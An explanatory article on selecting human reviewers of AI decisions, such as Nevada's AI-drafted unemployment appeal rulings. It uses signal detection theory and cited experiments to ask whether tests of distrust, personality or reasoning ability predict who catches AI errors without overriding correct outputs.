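# Selecting human reviewers of AI decisions for resistance to automation bias

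## What does it mean to select reviewers for resistance to automation bias?

Selecting reviewers for resistance to automation bias means using a test, a trait or a qualification to decide, before the work begins, who may check an AI system's output. Organisations that use AI to prepare decisions often require a reviewer to accept, change or reject the output before it takes effect. This protects people only if the reviewer notices when the system is wrong, and reviewers often don't. People tend to rely on an automated system's output more than the evidence warrants, which psychologists call automation bias, but some people seem to show it less than others.

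### One review job and its four outcomes

When someone in Nevada appeals an unemployment benefit decision, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing, takes evidence and writes a ruling. In March 2026 the state was weeks away from having a Google-run AI tool write the rulings, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The tool reviews the hearing material, checks the relevant law and produces a ruling in about five minutes. The referee must then sign it, after a review that an agency spokesperson put at 10 to 30 minutes. On paper, referees have full authority and accountability for the final decision in every case, according to the employment agency's own account of the project, Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025).

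The contract with Google required a success rate of 90%, with state workers judging which rulings were correct. At exactly that rate, the referees would receive 900 correct rulings and 100 wrong ones from 1,000 appeals. Each ruling then has two possible results, which makes four outcomes. The split between columns in this table is invented for illustration.

| | Referee signs the ruling | Referee rejects the ruling |
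|---|---|---|
| AI ruling correct (900) | Correct output accepted: 855 | Wrong override: 45 |
| AI ruling wrong (100) | Missed error: 40 | Error caught: 60 |

If every rejection reverses the result, 85 claimants get a wrong decision (40 missed errors plus 45 wrong overrides), compared with 100 without review. So these referees help only a little, even though they catch most of the tool's errors. If they caught the same 60 errors but also rejected 100 correct rulings, 140 claimants would get a wrong decision, and the state would do better without review. The number of errors caught is therefore not enough to judge a reviewer.

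### Automation bias and its two forms

*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) quotes the classic definition of automation bias, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, they use the cue as a mental shortcut instead of examining the evidence. A referee shows this bias by not reading the file because the AI has already ruled. If the referee reads the whole file, weighs the AI's ruling against it and still gets a hard case wrong, that is an ordinary mistake. The bias is hard to measure in real work because an outside observer sees the same thing in both cases, a signature on a wrong ruling.

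*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from automation bias: errors of commission, in which a person follows incorrect directions from the system, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. In tests on old appeals, Nevada's tool sometimes referred to the wrong state law, and a referee who signed such a ruling would commit an error of commission. The tool also sometimes failed to gather information from all the documents in an appeal, and a referee who didn't look for the missing information would commit an error of omission. The agency's director told The Nevada Independent that both faults had been fixed.

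Omission errors matter most where the AI decides which cases a person looks at. Blake reported in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Newsweek) that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in technology that analyses food-assistance cases and flags possible problems. A caseworker who carefully examines every flagged case can still miss all the errors in the unflagged ones. A selection test that shows candidates wrong advice and counts how often they follow it measures only resistance to commission errors.

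### How far present AI systems produce the bias

Much of the older research on automation bias concerns autopilots and alarm systems, but the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the bias carries over to current AI. The report cites evidence from AI-assisted decision-making, including medical diagnosis, and says that evidence from work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. It adds that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

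*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that gives a sense of how large automation bias can be. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers, with four years' experience on average, from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food-assistance rules. The 31 who worked unaided got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion beside every question, and the researchers had decided beforehand which suggestions would be wrong. On the easy questions, which unaided caseworkers mostly answered correctly, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two thirds.

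The same caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. When 96% to 100% of the suggestions were correct, they answered an average of 76% of the questions correctly. They got about 11 of 45 questions wrong, though at most two of the suggestions were wrong. Nearly all of those mistakes came from rejecting correct suggestions. On the hardest questions, caseworkers whose suggestions were all correct scored only 65%, compared with 22% for those without suggestions.

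Other settings show a weaker effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images and then saw an AI estimate. They abandoned a correct initial judgment after wrong advice in 38 of 560 AI-supported assessments, or about 7%, and corrected a wrong one after correct advice in 29. The 560 include cases in which the advice was right, so the 7% figure understates how often wrong advice misled the experts when they received it. Time pressure did not change how often this happened but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

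In some workplaces, people hardly defer to AI at all. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) drew on verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing whether to intervene in families. The caseworkers ignored mid-range scores, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and explained away disagreements with the scores by citing information about the family that the algorithm lacked. They seldom changed a decision to fit the score. Automation bias is well established with present AI systems, but its rate varies, and an organisation cannot assume that its own reviewers trust AI too much rather than too little.

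### Four places to put the fault

Suppose Nevada finds that its referees sign too many wrong rulings. It could respond in four ways, and each rests on a different diagnosis.

Selection changes who the reviewers are. It assumes that susceptibility to automation bias is a fairly stable trait that people have before they start the job and that a test can detect. If a reviewer is alert one week and careless the next, no entry test will help.

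Assignment keeps all the referees and changes which cases or roles they get. It addresses errors that arise when a referee is poorly matched to a case. A referee who spots every error in a dispute about misconduct at work may miss errors in one about self-employed earnings, so the agency can send that referee the misconduct cases.

An agency that trains its referees assumes they lack knowledge or habits they could acquire, such as knowing how the tool fails, which citations to look up, and when a fluent summary has probably left something out. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users' understanding of a system, which fall between training and selection. Such a standard mostly trains people if everyone gets the course and can retake the exam, but it selects among candidates if the agency gives the exam once and turns away those who fail.

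Process design changes the task, interface, workload, incentives or authority for every referee, on the assumption that most people would fail in the job as it stands. In one well-known technique, people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which extends the idea from human reviewers to AI systems, cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. In Nevada, a referee would record a provisional decision after the hearing, before opening the AI's ruling.

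The diagnoses can all be partly true. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, and those with more favourable attitudes towards AI also corrected fewer. Corrections therefore varied with both the task and the person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also treats effective oversight as a joint product of human, technical and organisational factors, and lists "Who is qualified to perform this oversight?" among the fundamental questions that still need answers.

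### What a correlation says about one person

Whether selection can work depends heavily on the selection test's validity, which is the correlation between people's test scores and their later performance as reviewers. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two scores move together across a group of people. It is 1 when the scores fall exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they fall exactly on a descending one, and 0 when a straight line doesn't help predict one score from the other.

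If a test has a validity of 0.3, and test scores and job performance both follow a normal distribution, a candidate who scores one standard deviation above average on the test beats 84% of the other candidates. The best prediction of that candidate's job performance is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 standard deviations above average, which beats only about 62% of them. Actual performance also varies widely around this prediction. Among people with the same test score, performance has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95, compared with 1.0 for candidates in general. As a result, 95% of people with this test score will perform between the 6th and the 98th percentile.

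If two candidates are picked at random, the chance that the one with the higher test score will be the better reviewer is, under the same assumption, ½ + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians.

| Validity (r) | Share of variation in performance that the test accounts for (r²) | Chance that the higher scorer is the better reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% |
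| 0.7 | 49% | 75% |

An organisation that fills hundreds of posts may gladly use a test that picks the better of two candidates 60% of the time, since the gains add up across the group. But for a candidate who loses a post to a higher scorer, there is a 40% chance that the organisation rejected the better reviewer.

A statistically significant result can also be nearly useless for choosing between applicants. In an experiment with 2,784 people, a simple correlation of about 0.04 between an attitude and missed errors is enough to pass the conventional test of significance, but it raises the chance of picking the better of two applicants only from 50% to 51%.

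Validity also depends on what counts as performance. If the agency scores its referees only on errors caught, a referee who rejects everything gets the highest score. If the agency then selects referees with a test that predicts this score, it will choose people who reject everything.

### The case for selecting, and the doubts about it

The best argument for selection is that organisations already choose who reviews the AI's output. Without a test, they choose by seniority, availability or who volunteered, none of which has any obvious connection with catching errors. A test with modest validity is worth having if it identifies good reviewers better than those criteria do.

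Supporters can add that people differ widely in how they handle the same system, and that if these differences exist before the job starts, an employer can use them from the first day. Aviation and the armed forces have long used tests to choose pilots and operators, reasoning that some jobs are too dangerous or too expensive to learn by failing. Researchers have extended the idea to automation. A US Air Force review covered the aptitudes that work with automation demands, and a 2012 gene study proposed selection in light of its results. Employers can also select reviewers without the supplier's help. A state agency that buys an AI tool from Google may have little say over its interface, but it chooses its own referees.

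The first objection is that nothing measurable may predict the behaviour well enough. The argument from seniority and availability works only if a test is a better way to select reviewers than those criteria, and the fact that people differ does not show that anyone can tell beforehand who will be more resistant. For a test to work, the differences have to last from one week to the next, hold across kinds of case, and show up in something a candidate can do or answer in an hour or two.

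A test that predicts performance can still raise fairness concerns if it has adverse impact, meaning a markedly lower pass rate for one protected group than for another. The weaker the prediction, the harder it is to justify that impact to the people affected. Laws that require human oversight, such as the EU's AI Act, do not settle whether an employer may screen for resistance to automation bias in this way.

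The money and effort spent on selection might also do more good elsewhere. Pilots are highly trained and their profession has a long history of selection, yet Kahn and colleagues find that interface design contributes to automation bias even among them. They also compare the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's AEGIS and conclude that organisations can use similar technology in very different ways, depending on doctrine, training and certification. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs, and that reviewers can become scapegoats for failures that began with the designers or the organisation. Even a carefully chosen referee will miss errors if given ten minutes for a file that needs an hour, and the agency may then blame the referee.

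## Should reviewers be chosen for distrusting AI or for spotting its errors?

Reviewers can catch AI errors in two ways. Some reject a large share of all the AI's outputs, including many of the wrong ones. Others can tell wrong outputs from correct ones and reject mainly the wrong ones. A count of missed errors doesn't distinguish between these groups, so an employer who wants reviewers skilled at spotting errors can easily hire distrustful ones instead. In the annotation experiment, for example, the AI sceptics who missed fewer errors may have been more perceptive or just more suspicious.

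### How signal detection theory separates skill from suspicion

Psychologists developed signal detection theory in the 1950s to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. It applies whenever someone has to sort cases into two kinds using imperfect evidence. A reviewer does this when judging whether each AI output is correct or wrong.

The theory assumes that each output arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but some correct ones look more suspicious than some wrong ones. In the simplest version, suspicion follows a normal distribution for wrong outputs and another, with the same spread, for correct ones. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, d′. The reviewer rejects any output that arouses more suspicion than some threshold. The position of that threshold, measured from the midpoint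 between the means, is the response criterion, c. A reviewer with a negative c rejects on slight suspicion, and one with a positive c rejects only on strong suspicion.

Nobody can observe suspicion directly, but two rates are enough to estimate both quantities. H is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and F is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. If the peaks lie at −d′/2 for correct outputs and d′/2 for wrong ones, then z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the sensitivity, and adding them gives the criterion:

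d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Someone who rejects 80% of outputs at random catches 80% of the errors. But H and F are then equal, so d′ is zero.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied this theory to AI oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. They argue that oversight is effective only if people reliably detect errors, which include unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. Unfairness is harder to score because someone first has to choose a standard of fairness. Rejecting an output may be correct under one standard and wrong under another, so a test that selects reviewers for spotting unfair outputs has to state its standard in advance.

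Langer and colleagues also note that features of the task, the system and the person can all affect both sensitivity and the criterion. Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring as signal detection, say that poorly designed interfaces and too little viewing time impair it, as do deficits of attention, motivation and training. A reviewer's d′ therefore partly reflects the interface and the time allowed. A test that gives candidates more time than the job does will overstate how well they will review.

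### Two reviewers and 1,000 decisions

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, of which 100 are wrong, and every override flips the decision.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (H) | 80% | 70% | – |
| Correct outputs rejected (F) | 30% | 5% | – |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.37 | 2.17 | – |
| Response criterion (c) | −0.16 | 0.56 | – |
| Missed errors | 20 | 30 | 100 |
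| Wrong overrides | 270 | 45 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 290 | 75 | 100 |

A would score highest on a test that counted only errors caught, but A's review leaves nearly three times as many wrong decisions as no review. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so rejecting 30% of the correct ones adds far more errors than the 80 that A catches.

A misses 10 fewer errors than B but makes 225 more wrong overrides, so A is preferable only if a missed error does more than 22.5 times as much harm as a wrong override.

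To become less suspicious, A would need to know how much suspicion justifies rejecting an output. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who are developing a work-sample test of AI use, give a formula for the best threshold in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. If correct decisions carry no separate value, the threshold is the ratio of correct to wrong outputs, multiplied by the harm of a wrong override and divided by the harm of a missed error. With nine correct outputs for every wrong one and equal harms, the threshold is 9. A should then reject an output only if A's level of suspicion is at least nine times as likely with a wrong output as with a correct one.

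If A followed this rule perfectly without becoming any more sensitive, A would catch about 18 errors and wrongly override about 10 correct outputs. That would leave 92 wrong decisions, hardly better than no review. B, following the same rule, would leave about 63. B could also become more suspicious if asked. To catch 80 errors, as A does, B would have to reject about 83 correct outputs, less than a third of A's 270. These figures assume that d′ stays the same when the threshold changes.

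### Algorithm aversion, the opposite failure

Rejecting too much is also a well-known failure. Researchers use the term algorithm aversion for people who ignore accurate recommendations or avoid the system altogether. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe overreliance and underreliance as opposite errors. They trace underreliance to overconfidence in one's own abilities, discomfort with automation, and distrust after seeing a machine make mistakes. The Los Angeles caseworkers who turned down correct chatbot suggestions lost points this way.

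Distrust of AI can look like good judgment if one sees only how often people reject its wrong answers. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to detecting deepfakes. People's own judgment conflicted with the AI's in about a third of cases. In these conflicts, people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong (H), but they also rejected the AI's answer 66% of the time when it was right (F). These rates give a d′ of only about 0.4, where d′ measures how well people distinguished the AI's wrong answers from its right ones.

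The AI was right in more of the conflicts than it was wrong (21% of all cases against 13%), so always deferring to it would have given the correct answer in about 62% of them. People ended up correct in about 52%. It isn't clear from these figures whether they distrusted algorithms in particular or were just attached to their first answer, but the damage to an employer is the same in either case.

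Reviewers who defer more can also appear to be better reviewers. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. The AI's advice was correct for 75% of the listings. Participants rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, a pooled d′ of about 0.3. They were right in 64% of cases, less often than if they had accepted all the advice.

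Some participants saw only the AI's verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, or a written explanation, or all of these. Accuracy rose from 62% with the simplest display to 67% with the fullest. People with the fullest display rejected less of the correct advice (23% instead of 32%), but they also caught less of the wrong advice (35% instead of 44%). They agreed with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, which raises accuracy when the AI is usually right. Ranking candidates by accuracy on a task like this would therefore favor people who defer to the AI, while ranking them by errors caught favors people who are suspicious of it.

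Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a similar split in an experiment in which 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Participants who received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than people working unaided (c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower), but their sensitivity did not differ significantly. Task knowledge predicted sensitivity but not the criterion. Here c measures how readily people said a theme was present, not how readily they rejected AI outputs, so it is indirect evidence about reviewers. In both experiments, though, changing the display shifted people's criterion without measurably improving their sensitivity. That is a reason to select reviewers for sensitivity and adjust their criterion afterwards through instructions and the interface.

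### Which measures of reliance could a test use?

Researchers define appropriate reliance as following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of this behaviour and found no settled way to measure it. In 20 of the studies, participants answered first, then saw the AI's advice, then gave a final answer.

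This procedure shows who changed their mind and whether they should have. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines four outcomes for cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI's advice is correct, but not both:

- Correct AI reliance: the first answer is wrong, and the person switches to the AI's correct one.
- Incorrect self-reliance: the first answer is wrong, and the person keeps it despite correct advice.
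- Correct self-reliance: the first answer is right, and the person keeps it despite wrong advice.
- Over-reliance: the first answer is right, and the person gives it up for the AI's wrong one.

Two ratios summarise these outcomes. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switches to the AI's advice, out of those where their first answer was wrong and the advice was correct. Relative self-reliance is the share in which they keep their first answer, out of those where it was correct and the advice was wrong. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, relative AI reliance averaged 34% and relative self-reliance averaged 80%.

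Studies also report cruder measures. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all final decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, studies use the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves towards the AI's estimate divided by the gap between that estimate and the person's first one. A pathologist who first estimates 20% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of advice of 0.5, whether the true value is 20% or 40%.

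A candidate can get an extreme score on most of these measures without checking anything:

| Measure | Candidate with an extreme score and no skill |
|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Accepts everything |
| Switch fraction, weight of advice | Always switches, or never does |
| Relative AI reliance | Always switches |
| Relative self-reliance | Never switches |
| Both relative measures together | None: a fixed habit gives 100% on one and 0% on the other |

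So only the two relative measures together could serve as the target of a selection test. They are closely related to d′. If we count only the cases where the reviewer's first answer conflicts with the AI's advice, relative self-reliance is H and one minus relative AI reliance is F.

That restriction is a serious drawback for choosing reviewers. If a candidate makes the same mistake as the AI, there is no conflict, so neither ratio counts the case. On the job, the reviewer would miss the error and the person affected would get a wrong decision. A candidate who tends to make the same mistakes as the AI could score well on both ratios and still miss many of its errors.

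Asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the AI's also causes a problem. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, want researchers to collect this first answer so that they can compare people's results with the best possible combination of human and AI judgment. But deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation also tends to reduce over-reliance. A test that requires a first answer may therefore make candidates seem less prone to over-reliance than they would be in a job where the AI's ruling is already on the screen. For such a job, d′ calculated over all the test cases is the better target. The relative measures suit jobs in which reviewers record their own view first.

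### What the test has to record

For every case, the test must record whether the AI output was wrong and whether the candidate rejected it. It therefore needs correct outputs as well as planted errors. Peh and colleagues recommend making some of the correct material surprising, so that candidates can't pass by rejecting whatever looks odd. Their scoring has separate requirements for catching errors and for leaving correct content alone, and a candidate must meet both.

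The test should also record what the candidate put in place of a rejected output. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question produces the right one, but a reviewer of a written ruling may spot a false citation and replace it with another false one, or strike out a correct paragraph while fixing a wrong one. Peh and colleagues therefore count corrections to individual statements rather than whole documents.

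A short test gives unstable scores. If a candidate catches every error, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. The usual remedy, which Peh and colleagues adopt, adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the total number of errors. Someone who catches 2 errors out of 2 then gets an H of 0.83, and someone who catches 10 out of 10 gets 0.95, so a perfect candidate's score depends on the length of the test. Chance affects scores even more. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, each person judged 16 listings, and the standard deviation of accuracy between people was 11.5 percentage points. Chance alone would produce about 12, so ranking those participants by accuracy would have been close to ranking them at random.

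The best criterion depends on the AI's error rate in the real job and on how harmful a missed error is compared with a wrong override, and the employer must supply both figures. A candidate's c on the test is also an unreliable guide to c at work, because people adjust their thresholds. Within Benk and Miller's 20 trials, some of the groups that saw recommendations lowered theirs significantly.

### When a plain sceptic is the right choice

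Some jobs do suit reviewer A. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* gives an example from pill dispensing, where a false alarm may cause a minor disruption and a miss could lead to a dispensing error. The study's conclusion is about the machine's threshold, but the same reasoning applies to the pharmacist, who may lose only a minute by rechecking a correct bottle. A ratio of 22.5 is plausible there, and also wherever a rejection sends the case to a second examiner instead of reversing it, since most of A's 270 wrong overrides would then take up time without producing wrong decisions.

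Scepticism also helps when the AI is often wrong. If A and B keep the same rejection rates and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, A leaves fewer wrong decisions once more than 71% of the outputs are wrong. If a missed error is five times as serious as a wrong override, that threshold falls to one third. In Berger and colleagues' model, a sceptical criterion likewise works better when people are more accurate than the AI, and a trusting one works better when they are less accurate. In one of their datasets, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone 51%, so those people did not need to be more sceptical.

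Even for a job where suspicion is useful, an employer should first ask whether someone like B would reject more often if told to. The sceptic is the right choice when no such person is available, or when the candidates are equally sensitive and differ only in their thresholds. If everyone available is like A, the employer should also consider using no reviewer. With an AI that is right nine times in ten, A improves on no review only if a missed error does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a wrong override.

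## Do personality, attitudes or cognitive ability predict who resists wrong AI advice?

Reasoning ability and a liking for hard thinking are the most promising signs of high sensitivity in candidates who have not yet reviewed anything. People who distrust AI tend to miss fewer of its errors, but they also tend to override correct advice more often. Personality traits have shown weak and inconsistent links to resisting wrong advice, and general trust questionnaires tend to predict people's stated trust in a system better than how they use it.

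Few of the studies behind these findings resemble real selection, in which candidates are tested before they do the job. Some researchers gave their questionnaires after the task, when participants already knew how they had used the AI. Others measured how often people followed advice but counted right and wrong advice together.

### Ability and personality in the US Air Force's review

The US Air Force expects more of its jobs to involve supervising automated systems and wants to know which aptitudes those jobs demand. Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020) did a meta-analysis for the Air Force's research laboratory, *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*. They pooled the correlations that earlier experiments had found between people's traits and their performance, giving more weight to larger samples.

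Spatial ability had the strongest correlation, 0.52, with performance on tasks that people did with the help of automation. The table gives the pooled correlations for some other traits. It also covers monitoring and multitasking, which are common in jobs that use automation but which researchers can test without it.

| Trait | Performance with automation | Monitoring | Multitasking |
|---|---|---|---|
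| Working memory (holding and updating information in mind) | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Attentional control, self-rated | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) | No studies found | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| Neuroticism | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.16 |

A validity of 0.52 would be high for any selection test, but the outcome here is performance with automation in general, so the correlation may have little to do with catching the system's errors. A drone operator with good spatial ability reads the map faster whether the automation is right or wrong, and would probably do well without it. Someone who checks written rulings hardly needs spatial ability. Brady and colleagues also looked for studies of complacency, or checking an automated system too little, which is much closer to automation bias. They cite individual experiments in which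 people with better attentional control were less complacent, but found too few comparable studies to estimate a correlation.

Conscientiousness, which means being careful, organised and self-disciplined, has a correlation of 0.26 with performance (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.42). If the true value is 0.08, the more conscientious of two candidates will be the better performer 53% of the time, and if it is 0.42, 64% of the time. Conscientious people did slightly worse at multitasking in every study that Brady and colleagues found, possibly because they prefer to handle the details themselves. In a 2017 experiment by Lin, conscientious people relied less on automation when the workload was heavy, and they were less accurate and missed more tasks. In a review job, the same habit might reduce missed errors but add wrong overrides, or it might lengthen the queue.

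The other personality results are weaker still. Agreeableness had a correlation of 0.15, and openness had a small correlation that was not significant. The estimate for extraversion was close to zero, but its interval, from −0.44 to 0.36, is too wide to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The review's correlation of +0.31 between boredom proneness and performance looks like a mistake, because the review explains it by the difficulty of staying attentive during long periods of monitoring, which would make the correlation negative. The sign needs to be checked in the original studies before the figure is used to select reviewers.

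Brady and colleagues warn that the experiments probably understate the role of personality. Many experimenters used very short questionnaires, such as one with ten items for five traits, and often did not report how reliable the questionnaires were. Unreliable scores lower the measured correlation between a trait and performance. If a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.5 has a correlation of 0.2 with performance, a perfectly reliable one would have a correlation of 0.2/√0.5, or about 0.28. An employer would benefit from a stronger correlation only by using a longer and better questionnaire than most of the experimenters did.

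In *The impact of personality traits on automation complacency in human-machine collaborative systems*, Yuan, Han and Sun (2025) recorded the performance, brain activity and complacency questionnaire answers of 48 people using a simulator that presents several tasks at once. People who were low in conscientiousness, low in agreeableness or high in openness were more likely to be complacent.

With 48 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.28 to be statistically significant, and an observed correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.54. The conscientiousness finding fits the Air Force figures. The agreeableness finding is harder to explain, because Brady and colleagues found that agreeable people report more trust in automation, which ought to make them more complacent.

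Xavier, Hughes and Korunka (2026), in *Mindfulness, creative self-efficacy, and communal-agentic orientation in human–AI decision-making*, asked 549 professionals in the UK to choose a budget allocation, showed them AI input and let them choose again. About 28% changed their answer. Even in a sample this large, mindfulness, confidence in one's own creativity and traits such as warmth or assertiveness did not predict who would. The effect of mindfulness varied with creative confidence, but it was not significant among either the more or the less confident participants. The researchers counted any change of answer, including moves away from the AI's suggestion, so even a strong result would not have identified people who resist wrong advice.

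### Do AI sceptics catch more errors?

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the annotation experiment with 2,784 people. Participants looked at tables from company reports and judged whether an AI had correctly extracted a greenhouse gas figure. The researchers had prepared the supposed AI suggestions themselves to control where the errors fell. Each person checked ten tables. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, and only the other seven, four of which were wrong, counted towards the scores.

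Beck and colleagues surveyed 3,187 people about AI and automation a week before inviting them to the task. Only 1,230 of them completed the task, so the researchers recruited other people to fill the remaining places. The attitude results are therefore based on 44% of the participants. In one respect this is the best design among these studies, because the questionnaire came before the task and seemed unrelated to it.

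The researchers divided these 1,230 people into four equal groups by attitude. The two more sceptical groups missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but they also made more wrong overrides. Favourable attitudes were still linked to more missed errors and lower accuracy when the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, time spent and the experimental conditions. They call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance in the experiment, ahead of demographic factors.

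The sceptics' higher accuracy may be due in large part to the AI's error rate, since 57% of the scored suggestions were wrong. Suppose sceptics reject 5 percentage points more of all suggestions, right or wrong. With four in seven suggestions wrong, catching more errors would raise their accuracy by about 2.9 points and overriding more correct suggestions would lower it by about 2.1, for a net gain of about 0.7 points. If only 10% of suggestions were wrong, the same habit would raise accuracy by 0.5 points and lower it by 4.5, for a net loss of 4 points. The results are therefore consistent with sceptics differing from the others only in their response criterion, meaning how readily they reject a suggestion.

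The 1,554 participants without attitude scores performed much like those who favoured AI. Beck and colleagues suggest that an organisation would normally get people like these if it recruited annotators without a survey. The sceptics who came back after a week may also have been unusually diligent, in which case diligence would explain some of the performance attributed to their scepticism.

The experiment also tested three features of the task. One was a requirement, applied to half the participants, to supply the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. The extra work seems to have made these participants more reluctant to reject anything, so they missed more errors but made fewer wrong overrides. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher in the descriptive comparison, at 68% against 66%, and did not differ significantly in the regression. The abstract of *Bias in the Loop* emphasises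 the missed errors, which makes the requirement look more harmful than the full results suggest.

The other two features made no clear difference. People who began with three wrong suggestions were no more careful afterwards than those who began with three correct ones. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve accuracy either.

The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of errors such as two confused digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. Someone who distrusts AI but doesn't know those rules has little besides general suspicion to help them spot such errors.

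### Need for cognition and reasoning ability

Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. Psychologists measure it with a questionnaire about habits and preferences rather than a test of thinking ability. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) cites four earlier papers in which people with a higher need for cognition relied less on incorrect AI recommendations.

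*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studied need for cognition and reasoning ability together, with 1,372 people in three experiments and a small additional sample. Participants attempted seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. A chatbot beside each puzzle followed hidden instructions to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, and participants could consult it or ignore it. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 73% of the time, rejected its answer and found the right one 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time.

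After the puzzles, participants answered questions about their need for cognition and their trust in AI, and took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence. Shaw and Nave report the results as odds ratios. Each ratio shows how the odds of following the chatbot's wrong answer, rather than correcting it, change with each standard deviation increase in a trait. When failed corrections are excluded, people followed the wrong answer in 79% of cases. The last column shows how each ratio would change that rate for someone who starts at 79%.

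| Trait, one standard deviation higher | Odds ratio | Wrong answers followed, starting from 79% |
|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | 0.46 | 63% |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.37 | 58% |
| Trust in AI | 4.36 | 94% |

These are large effects, but the individual experiments were less consistent. In the first, people with higher fluid intelligence followed less of the wrong advice, while need for cognition had no clear effect. In the second, neither trait predicted how often people followed the chatbot, but that analysis combined right and wrong advice. Someone who is good at telling them apart will follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, which can leave the total unchanged. Trust did predict how often people followed the chatbot in the second experiment. This pattern suggests that trust mainly affects the threshold for rejecting advice, and that the other two traits may have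 more to do with sensitivity, the ability to tell right advice from wrong.

The choice of puzzles probably favoured both of those traits. The chatbot's errors were tempting answers to trick questions, which people who reason well and like to think hard are more likely to see through. But a reviewer who finds a plausible citation in an unemployment ruling has to look it up, however well they reason. High fluid intelligence also helps people solve the puzzles unaided, so some of its apparent protection against wrong advice is skill at the task. The puzzles themselves tested cognitive reflection, so the experiments don't show whether an employer could use a Cognitive Reflection Test to predict who will catch errors in other work.

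The effect of need for cognition was much smaller in another set of experiments. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer, which could be true or false, and afterwards completed a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. Across three experiments, the chatbot persuaded people 3.9 percentage points less often for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition.

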